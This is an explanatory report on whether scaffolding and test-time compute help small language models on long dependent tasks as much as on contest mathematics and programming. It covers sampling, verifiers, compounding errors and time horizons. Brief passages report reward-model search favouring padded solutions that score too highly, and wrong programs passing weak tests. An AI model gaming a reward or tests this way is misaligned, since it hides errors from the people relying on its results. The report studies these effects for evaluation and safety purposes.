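# Does scaffolding help small AI models on long multi-step tasks, or mainly on short checkable problems?

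## What exactly is claimed, and what do the terms mean?

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Users can get better results from it without changing the model by letting it reason longer before it answers, running it many times and keeping the best result, or connecting it to a browser or command line and letting it work through a task step by step. Small models, which are small enough to run on a single computer, gain a great deal from these methods on mathematics and programming contests. Researchers disagree about whether they gain as much on long tasks, where each step depends on the ones before. The answer matters to businesses because small models cost less, and to people who assess the risks of AI because anyone can download a small open model and run it where its developer can neither see nor stop it.

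### Models, scaffolds and test-time compute

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Here, a small model is one that runs on a single consumer or workstation graphics processor (GPU), which currently limits it to about 35 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) also defines a small model by hardware, as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user. The paper counted most models under 10 billion parameters as small in 2025. This limit rises as hardware improves, so older results about "small" models often concern much smaller ones.

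Some models, built as a "mixture of experts", use only part of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active ones. The active count determines how much computing each token takes, but all 235 billion parameters must be held in memory, so this is not a small model. It has open weights, meaning its developer has published the parameters and anyone can download, run and alter them.

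A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model. It supplies tools, manages what the model sees and what it can look up later, and may call the model repeatedly. Many scaffolds follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it gives an answer. A model running in such a loop is called an agent.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. It can go toward longer reasoning, parallel attempts, or more steps in an environment. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested all three with Google's Gemma 3 12B on web-browsing tasks from the WebArena benchmark. For longer reasoning, they prompted the model to think again before each action. For parallel attempts, they sampled three to seven candidate actions at each step and took a majority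 vote. For more steps, they told the model to reconsider whenever it said it had finished, and let it continue acting. More steps raised the success rate from about 24% to 28%, while the same amount of compute raised it by less than three points with either of the other two methods. They explain that another step brings in new information from the web page, while longer reasoning only rearranges what the model already has. However, with 62 test tasks, a four-point rise is only two or three more tasks completed, which is weak evidence for ranking the three methods.

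These forms can also be combined by running several long sessions in parallel, and how the budget is split among sessions affects the results. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that three sessions did better than either one long session or ten short ones on a shape-packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens.

Pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k parallel attempts succeeds. If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one right answer in twenty attempts. A right answer still has to be picked out from the other attempts. A verifier is anything that judges candidates, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model, and best@k is the success rate of the one attempt that the verifier picks out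 of k.

Best@k equals pass@k when the verifier is perfect and falls below it when the verifier is flawed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that extra attempts cannot close this gap. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong but still passing the tests. Resampling until an attempt passes will then give a right answer two times in three, however many attempts are allowed, so it cannot match a stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first try. In the paper's experiments on two sets of short coding problems, weaker models more often produced wrong answers that passed the tests, which lowers the accuracy that resampling can reach for the models that most need help. A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts no false proofs.

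### Length and checkability are separate properties

Researchers measure the length of a task either in dependent steps or in the time a person needs to complete it. When counting steps, they use step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly, and horizon length, the number of steps it can complete without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It describes how hard a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent can run.

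METR deliberately does not count a collection of independent problems as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a manager could give them to a thousand people at once. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

A task is checkable if somebody can easily and reliably judge whether its result is right or wrong. A programming-contest problem is short and checkable because it fits on a page and the judges' test cases can check a solution in seconds. Repairing a fault in a large code repository is long, since it takes hours of reading, editing and running the program, but the project's tests can still check the result. Running a business for a month is long and hard to check because the owner makes hundreds of decisions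 about prices, stock and staff, and nobody can tell from the final bank balance which of them were good.

Comparing the contest with the business cannot show whether length or poor checkability causes the damage. The repository repair can separate the two, and some evidence from large models suggests that checking matters on both short and long tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models far larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. They told the model whether each submission was correct in one condition, and only that its answer had been saved in the other. The correctness signal helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repository tasks, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that need no tools.

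"Checkable" can mean that a researcher can check the result or that the agent can check its own work. A researcher can grade a finished run with a hidden test suite, but those tests don't help an agent that can't see the results. The agent benefits only when it has its own verifier to use while it works.

### The sceptical reading and its opponents

The sceptical view is that extra test-time compute helps small models mainly on short problems with checkable answers. On long tasks, according to this view, compounding errors, weak plans and unreliable tool calls limit small models, and a scaffold does little to fix these problems. Amplifying a small model would therefore add much less hazard than its mathematics scores suggest.

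In a December 2024 essay quoted by Willison (2024), Narayanan, Stroebl and Kapoor defended the intuitive view that inference scaling suits problems with "clear correct answers, such as coding or mathematical problem solving", in contrast to tasks such as writing. A Microsoft Research study, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), likewise describes longer reasoning as effective for mathematics but less clearly beneficial elsewhere. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the author expects extra compute to keep helping over a wide range in easy-to-check domains, but at a poor rate, such as eight times the compute for twice the time horizon.

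A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake, if errors are independent and it never corrects one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on this effect, reports that larger models execute correctly for far more turns than smaller ones. Tool use adds other failures, even on short tasks. Wang and Brorsson (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, ran 27 models of roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer on financial tasks, with at most five turns of interaction. Tools improved the quality of the answers, but the share of runs that returned a valid response fell from 99.7% to 79.9%, and to 72.0% when a supervising agent delegated the work to specialist agents.

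Some of the trouble with long tasks is not due to small model size. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested leading models on long tasks and found no consistent gain from longer sessions or more attempts. In longer sessions, agents failed on problems they had solved with smaller budgets. Given several attempts, they often produced a correct answer but failed to choose it. McFadyen and colleagues did find substantial gains on several multi-step benchmarks, using mostly newer models and a scaffold that summarised old context, so part of this problem may already have eased.

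The conclusion about hazard needs one more premise, namely that the dangerous uses of a model are long tasks of this difficult kind.

Belcak and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA take the other side. They hold that small models are powerful enough for the language work inside agents, suit it better in operation, and cost less. They argue that most of the calls an agent makes to its model are narrow and repetitive, such as parsing a command, filling in a template, or writing a routine function. A small model tuned for such a call can handle it, and serving a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. They conclude that developers should use small models by default and call a large one sparingly. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) takes the same position. NVIDIA has a commercial stake in the argument because it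 offers models and software for building systems that mix small and large models.

Belcak and colleagues respond to the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small model of the same generation. They argue that developers can fine-tune the small model for its task, give it more test-time compute until it is reliable enough, and break hard problems into simple pieces. The sceptics doubt that extra compute and decomposition will make small models reliable enough on long tasks.

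The NVIDIA team estimates what share of model calls small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, a workflow tool; and 70% in Cradle, which operates desktop programs. These figures are judgements about each agent's design, not counts of tasks completed after small models were swapped in. The remaining calls include architectural reasoning, adaptive planning and recovery from unexpected errors. A model that can handle nine calls in ten may still fail every task if each task includes a call it can't handle. Both camps could therefore be right, since one is making a claim about calls and the other about whole tasks.

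Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found something close to this in *AgentFloor*. They ran 16 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5, on 30 tool-use tasks across six difficulty grades. Google's Gemma 4 26B scored about the same as GPT-5 overall (60.0% against 59.6%). On the hardest grade, which requires planning under standing constraints over 8 to 12 tool calls, Gemma scored 0% and GPT-5 scored 10%. Ministral 3, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 16% on that grade, so size alone doesn't explain the results. The grade has only five tasks, a task of a dozen tool calls is not long by METR's measure, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

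### Lift, gap and level

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three quantities. Lift is how much scaffolding raises a model's score. Gap is how far the model still falls short of a larger one. Level is whether the model is good enough to do a given task. *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026) provides figures for all three. The study gave Qwen3 models web search, code execution and a memory tool, and tested them on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for agents. The table uses each model's best overall setting with tools and its best without them.

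| | 4B model | 32B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 10.9% | 12.7% | 1.8 points |
| With tools | 18.2% | 25.5% | 7.3 points |
| Lift from tools | 7.3 points | 12.7 points | |
| Hardest questions solved, with tools | 1 of 26 | 3 of 26 | |

The 4B model with tools beat the 32B model without them, which is a success for scaffolding if judged by lift. But when both models have tools, the gap between them is four times as large as when neither does. The level stays low for both, and the 4B model still fails more than four in five questions and nearly all of the hardest ones. Web searches made up roughly 70 to 90% of the tool calls, so much of the lift probably comes from access to facts and less from better planning.

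Lift shows whether scaffolding is worth using. The gap matters to a buyer choosing between models or a defender trying to stay ahead of an attacker. The level usually matters most for judging hazard, because a model that can do something harmful is still dangerous even if a larger one does it better.

The gap also depends on what the comparison holds equal. *Timely Machine* (2026) found that in a text adventure game with instant tools and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, an 8B model beat 14B and 32B models because it was faster and could make more moves. Models of 4B and below stayed behind despite their speed. What a model of a given size can do also changes with each generation. Couch's *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding* (2026), a personal test on a small code-restructuring job, found that an 8B model matched GPT-4.1, a large model from 2025, while none of the 4B models managed the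 job.

All of these scores come from frozen models, whose parameters stay as the developer released them. Shen and colleagues later trained Gemma 3 12B on its own successful browsing runs, raising the step limit as training proceeded. Its score on the full WebArena set of 812 tasks rose from 18.3% to 26.1%, against about 60% for the best proprietary agents. Training is a different intervention from scaffolding, so this gain shouldn't be credited to scaffolding. It does show that users can improve an open-weight model by training it further, although this training ran on data-centre GPUs that few hobbyists own. The distinction between frozen and trained models also matters to the dispute with Belcak and colleagues, whose small models are specialists tuned for their tasks. A frozen general-purpose model's failure on a long task is only weak evidence against their view.

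## Why do small models gain so much on mathematics and competitive programming?

A language model draws each token at random from a set of likely ones, so its answer to a contest problem varies between attempts. A model that usually fails may sometimes succeed. Many of the gains of small models come from making many attempts and finding the good ones. Others come from letting each attempt run longer and, increasingly, from training.

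### How repeated sampling raises coverage

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 independent attempts, by the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage is the share of a benchmark's problems that at least one attempt solves.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so two models that both score 5% on a benchmark with one attempt can gain very different amounts from more attempts. If the first model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, a hundred attempts raise its coverage to 99.4%. If the second always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, its coverage stays at 5% however many attempts it makes. Real models fall between these extremes, with some problems that need a few attempts and others that need thousands. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a model needs about 7,000 attempts for a 50% chance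 of solving the problem.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. Some of the MATH gain is probably luck, since many of the answers are small whole numbers and 10,000 guesses will hit a lot of them. The researchers read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems by the larger Llama-3-8B and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but they did not check Pythia's solutions this way.

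None of the eight Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problem even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data included little code. For a fixed amount of computation, Llama-3-8B covered more of the mathematics problems than Llama-3-70B, but the 70B model almost always covered more of the CodeContests problems.

### Finding the right answer among the attempts

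Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, only helps a user who can tell which attempt succeeded. On MATH, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of their best automatic method for choosing an answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

In majority voting, the simplest such method, the scaffold submits the most common answer. This can work even when most attempts are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and its errors are spread over many different answers, a vote among a hundred attempts will nearly always pick the right one. But if a single wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the vote will usually pick that, and more attempts make this more likely. In these experiments, voting stops improving at around 100 attempts, because by then it has settled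 on each problem's most common answer, even if a rarer one is correct. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most proofs, since two correct proofs rarely match.

A reward model is a model trained to score answers, and a process reward model scores each step of a solution. In principle, a reward model can pick out a correct answer that appears only once, but its scores are imperfect, and a search for high scores tends to find solutions that are rated too highly. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that heavy search produced solutions padded with repetitive steps, or cut down to one or two steps, because the reward model scored them highly. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* that some reward models did worse than a plain majority vote when scoring solutions from a model they weren't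 trained on.

Unit tests check a program by running it, which is far more reliable, but they only cover the inputs somebody thought to include. In one problem that Stroebl and colleagues studied, a model had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Errors like this become more common as the number of attempts grows, because the model solves easy problems within a few tries and later attempts go almost entirely to hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

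The researchers then assigned a penalty to those errors. When the penalty for a wrong program that passes the tests was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even with free computation. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. They deliberately used a limited set of tests so they could compare it with a fuller one, and better tests would allow more attempts.

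A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) combines such a checker with a scaffold that runs a model through repeated sessions of solving, reviewing and verifying. The system solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formalised university contest problems. On a sample of 50 of them, the underlying models solved at most three when simply asked to. These were large models, including GPT-5.6, so the result shows the value of the checker and scaffold more than what a small model could do with them.

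### When thinking longer beats trying again

Sampling only adds more attempts, while sequential thinking can make each attempt more likely to succeed, because the model writes down intermediate results and builds on them. This matters most when a short answer would almost never be correct. If a problem takes ten steps of algebra that the model can't do without writing them out, one long attempt may succeed where a thousand quick guesses fail. The two methods can also be combined. If thinking raises the success rate from nearly zero to 10%, repeated sampling can then make it likely that at least one attempt is correct.

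*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that forces a model to think longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait". Accuracy rises with the extra tokens, up to a point. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that with mid-sized models this kind of prompting raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. It attributes much of the early gain to more varied answers rather than better reasoning, and reports steadier results from splitting the same budget among several separate chains of thought and taking a vote.

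The reverse held on tasks that required carrying out many dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested Gemma 3 12B and found that voting among quick answers helped only slightly, far less than thinking with the same number of tokens. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared the main strategies on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that the best one depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget.

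### What the experiments of 2024 and 2025 found

The central finding of Snell and colleagues in 2024 had already been that the effect of extra attempts and revisions depends on a problem's difficulty. They gave 500 MATH problems to PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and sorted them into five levels by how often it solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers, and a process reward model to score solutions. On easy problems, spending the whole budget on successive revisions worked best, since the first answer was usually close. On harder problems, a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked better, because a fresh start may find a different approach. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

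Choosing the method to suit a problem's difficulty let the researchers match the standard approach of sampling many answers and taking the highest-scoring one, with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem. When revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers had to select from the whole chain of answers instead of taking the last.

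They also asked whether a small model with extra thinking time could replace one about 14 times larger. The small model takes less computation to train, and their comparison lets it use the savings to answer questions. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one may multiply its computation per question by M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R is the number of tokens generated in use per token of training data. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model gets about 258 times its normal computation per question. With R = 22, it gets only 16 times. The small model won on easy and medium problems, especially with the larger allowance, and the larger model won on hard problems or under heavy use. For somebody who downloads an open model, the training is already done, so the relevant allowance is close to 14 times, the end of the range less favourable to the small model.

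Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to a much wider range of sizes, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and reward models from 1.5 to 72 billion. They picked the best search method for each combination. The table shows some of their scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
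| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models shrinks from 52 points to 15. On GAIA, by contrast, Żywot and colleagues found that tools widened the gap between a 4B and a 32B model. Part of the difference between these results is a ceiling effect, since the 72B model had only 16 points left to gain, but the small models' gains are still real and very large.

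The result in the paper's title is more fragile. With a budget of 512 attempts, the 1B model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 71.4% with one attempt, a difference of four problems. On AIME 2024, a harder contest with 30 problems, the 1B model scored 10.0% and the 405B model 23.3%. A 3B model beat the 405B model on both. The small models also sometimes relied on much larger reward models. The 91.0% for Qwen2.5 7B used a 72B reward model. With a 7B reward model it scored 88.0%, which is still well above voting.

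Training helped more than search on AIME 2024, the harder contest. DeepSeek trained a 7B model on 800,000 worked solutions from its much larger R1 model, and the trained model scored 63.3% in a single attempt. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B scored 36.7% with search and the 72B reward model.

### Where small models stand in 2026

Small models have since caught up with much larger ones on several contest benchmarks. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. The table compares its scores with those of Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model that Google has since superseded.

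| Benchmark | VibeThinker-3B, one attempt | With 32 attempts and self-checking | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 97.1% | 91.7% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2% | – | 87.4% |
| OJBench (programming) | 38.6% | – | 58.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 70.2% | 72.9% | 91.9% |

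VibeThinker also passed 123 of 128 submissions to LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, too recent to have been in most training data. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128. The rest of the ranking looks unreliable, because the large model GLM-5 passed only 98, although it beats VibeThinker by five points on LiveCodeBench and by 16 on OJBench. The 3B model has reached the level of large models on contest mathematics and easier programming problems, but is still clearly behind on harder programming.

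Most of the gain comes from training. The self-checking method added less than one problem out of 30 on AIME 2026. It draws 32 solutions, extracts five key claims from each, and has the same model try to refute them. It then weights each solution's vote by the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so one refuted claim cuts the vote to about a third. By comparison, VibeThinker scores 94.3% on AIME 2026, while SmolLM3, an ordinary 3B reasoning model, scores 41.0%. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) gives more direct evidence from VibeThinker's predecessor, reporting that training raised its 1.5B base model from 0 to 55.9 on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench.

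Training and test-time compute are hard to separate completely, because much of the training teaches the model to use more test-time compute. VibeThinker's developers gave it a context window of about 64,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and they found that cutting its reasoning short early in training did lasting damage. A "single attempt" by such a model can already contain a lot of reasoning, including false starts and corrections.

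Test-time compute adds much more on full proofs. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes SU-01, a model built from an existing one, with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), SU-01 scored 21 points out of 42 when it answered directly and 35 with a loop in which it checks and repairs its own proofs. On the 2026 US olympiad, the loop raised its score from 15 to 35, equal to the best human total that year. The weights were the same both times, so the gain came from inference. The loop works partly because the developers had trained the model to find and fix errors in proofs, a skill that the models of 2024 mostly lacked.

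Larger models have also improved. With the scaffold from *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, the large open model Kimi K3 earned full marks at the 2026 IMO. SU-01 still failed one problem in each of its two olympiads.

### Where the gains stop

Some problems stay out of reach however many attempts a model makes, even for the 550-billion-parameter model NVIDIA entered in the 2026 IMO. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) drew their first 384 attempts at each problem from three differently trained versions of the model, because doubling one version's attempts had added little in their tests, while a second version solved problems the first could not. The system won gold with 30 points but earned only one point each on Problems 3 and 6. When the researchers let it continue after the contest, it found a partial solution to Problem 6 after more than eight hours, worth four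 of seven points in an unofficial grading, but made no progress on Problem 3.

Selection failed on those same two problems. The system's verifiers and a separate jury of models both scored the proofs higher than the official graders did. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot the models share, which more judgements from similar models would not remove.

Extra computation also does little for missing knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that voting among up to 15 answers did not consistently improve accuracy on factual questions. It did reduce false answers, largely because the models declined to answer more often. Similarly, 32 attempts and self-checking closed less than three points of a 22-point gap for VibeThinker on GPQA-Diamond. Those science questions are as easy to grade as AIME answers, so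 a checkable answer isn't enough by itself to produce large gains. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning methods compress into few parameters while broad knowledge does not. That remains a hypothesis, but it would explain why small models do so well in contests, where the problem statement contains nearly everything a contestant needs.

### What makes contests so favourable

Attempts at contest problems are short. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs twenty attempts on average, which is far more practical when each takes a minute than when each takes a day. The attempts are also independent because each starts from the same problem statement, so a scaffold can run hundreds at once.

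A failed attempt at a proof or a programming problem also leaves nothing to undo. But an agent that has sent an email or overwritten a file may be less likely to succeed on its next try, so the coverage formula with a fixed success rate no longer applies. Software developers can often avoid this problem by restoring the original code before each run, which lets them sample whole agent runs as well.

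Finally, contest answers are easy to check, although contestants can't always use the check themselves. Brown and colleagues counted a CodeContests problem as solved if any of 10,000 programs passed the hidden tests, which assumes unlimited submissions. Checks are just as valuable during training. VibeThinker and SU-01 were trained with automatic graders that rewarded correct answers, so small models get much of their skill at a single attempt from the same checks that help them choose among many.

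## How do errors compound over many steps, and does model size matter?

A model that fails a contest problem can start again from the same problem statement. On a long task, each step builds on earlier results, so one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. As a result, two models with almost the same score on short questions can perform very differently on long tasks.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

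If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s. Solving p^H = s gives H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Chance of completing 200 steps |
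|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 98% |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A small model with 99% step accuracy and a large one with 99.9% would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps, but the large one's horizon would be ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this formula to argue that progress on short benchmarks can seem to level off while the length of the tasks a model can complete keeps growing quickly.

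The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, and neither is true of most real work. In a software repair, for example, diagnosing the fault is harder than opening a file. If a model is 99.99% accurate on 98 steps and 70% accurate on the other two, it succeeds about 49% of the time, and doubling the number of easy steps barely changes that. Accuracy can also fall during a task as the context fills up.

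A model can complete longer tasks if it corrects its own errors. If a model with 99% step accuracy repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate drops to 0.1% and its 50% horizon, the task length it can complete half the time, rises from 69 steps to 693. A failed test or an error message can prompt such a repair. But the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a finding that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

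### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks, measuring length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), where T is its 50% time horizon. T then acts like a radioactive half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

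If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its 80% time horizon should be about 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

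Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task. The probability of success is 0.5^((t/T)^k), where t is the task's length and T is the length at which success is 50%. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a k below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. He put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

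With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant rate. But it is less reliable on short tasks. If its 50% horizon is ten hours, its 99% horizon is about 31 seconds, compared with nearly nine minutes under a constant rate.

These estimates for very high reliability are shaky. Hamilton found that METR's usual logistic curve fits the data about as well, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also found that the two kinds of curve predict unseen tasks about equally well. Part of the difficulty is that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which distorts the whole fit. When the analyst counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, a steeper curve fitted best, and the estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell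 from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had only improved.

Hamilton takes the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. Ord had already raised another explanation in 2025, that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Agents would fail nearly all of the long tasks that are harder per minute, so their remaining successes would come from the easier ones. The overall success rate would then decline more slowly as tasks get longer, even if no agent ever recovered from an error. These explanations are hard to separate using METR's data, which come from different tasks of different lengths.

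Stronger models had much lower failure rates throughout, but Hamilton found no link between k and a model's size or capability. The developers of many of these models have not published parameter counts, so this finding is better evidence about capability than about size. Experiments on open models of known sizes test the effect of size more directly.

### Larger models last longer even when given the plan

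An agent can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly or carries out a good plan incorrectly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolates the third cause by giving models both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan was a series of these words, supplied one per turn. The model had to look up each word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out any reasoning.

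The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn. In both families, larger models lasted many more turns, although the task needed no extra knowledge or cleverness. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

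The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when given either task alone. Keeping a running total of numbers supplied directly was harder, and accuracy slowly fell. Having to look up the numbers as well as keep the total was harder still. The models therefore seem to struggle mainly with keeping track of a changing value while doing something else. Some of Qwen3-8B's errors were more trivial, since it often wrote out the whole sum where the rules allowed only the answer.

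The researchers suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits whose errors partly cancel out. Majority voting should imitate this redundancy, but it helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly, not enough to match a larger model.

Size also made a large difference in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), which gave a 400-step bookkeeping task to Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. The models had to number each record, do a small sum and flag any record they had seen before. The table shows how often they made their first mistake in flagging repeats after step 173, and the horizon the simple formula gives for that error rate.

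| Model | Error rate per step | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3% | about 53 steps |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.16% | about 430 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.046% | about 1,500 steps |

The 32B figure is imprecise because it rests on only two errors, but both larger models clearly did better than the 8B model. Model size mattered less for numbering the records. The 8B model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps, while the 4B model lost count in 14 of 20 runs and the 32B model in two. A model's horizon on one kind of step may therefore be a poor predictor of its horizon on another.

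### Errors in the context lead to more errors

In the running-total experiment, accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. The growing context or the mistakes in it could have caused the drop. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. The errors are therefore not independent, and p^t overestimates how well the model will do on a long run.

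Larger models coped better with length but not with errors in their history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct, but they got worse as the share of errors in it rose. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found both effects in longer pieces of writing, where changing the correctness of a model's earlier output affected its later accuracy, and length separately reduced accuracy.

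A single wrong value can also persist simply because the model builds on it. Serval made one record number in Qwen3-8B's history ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a line stating the true count preceded each new record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The experimenter supplied the true count here, but ordinary software can also keep count, so a scaffold could prevent this particular error without a better model.

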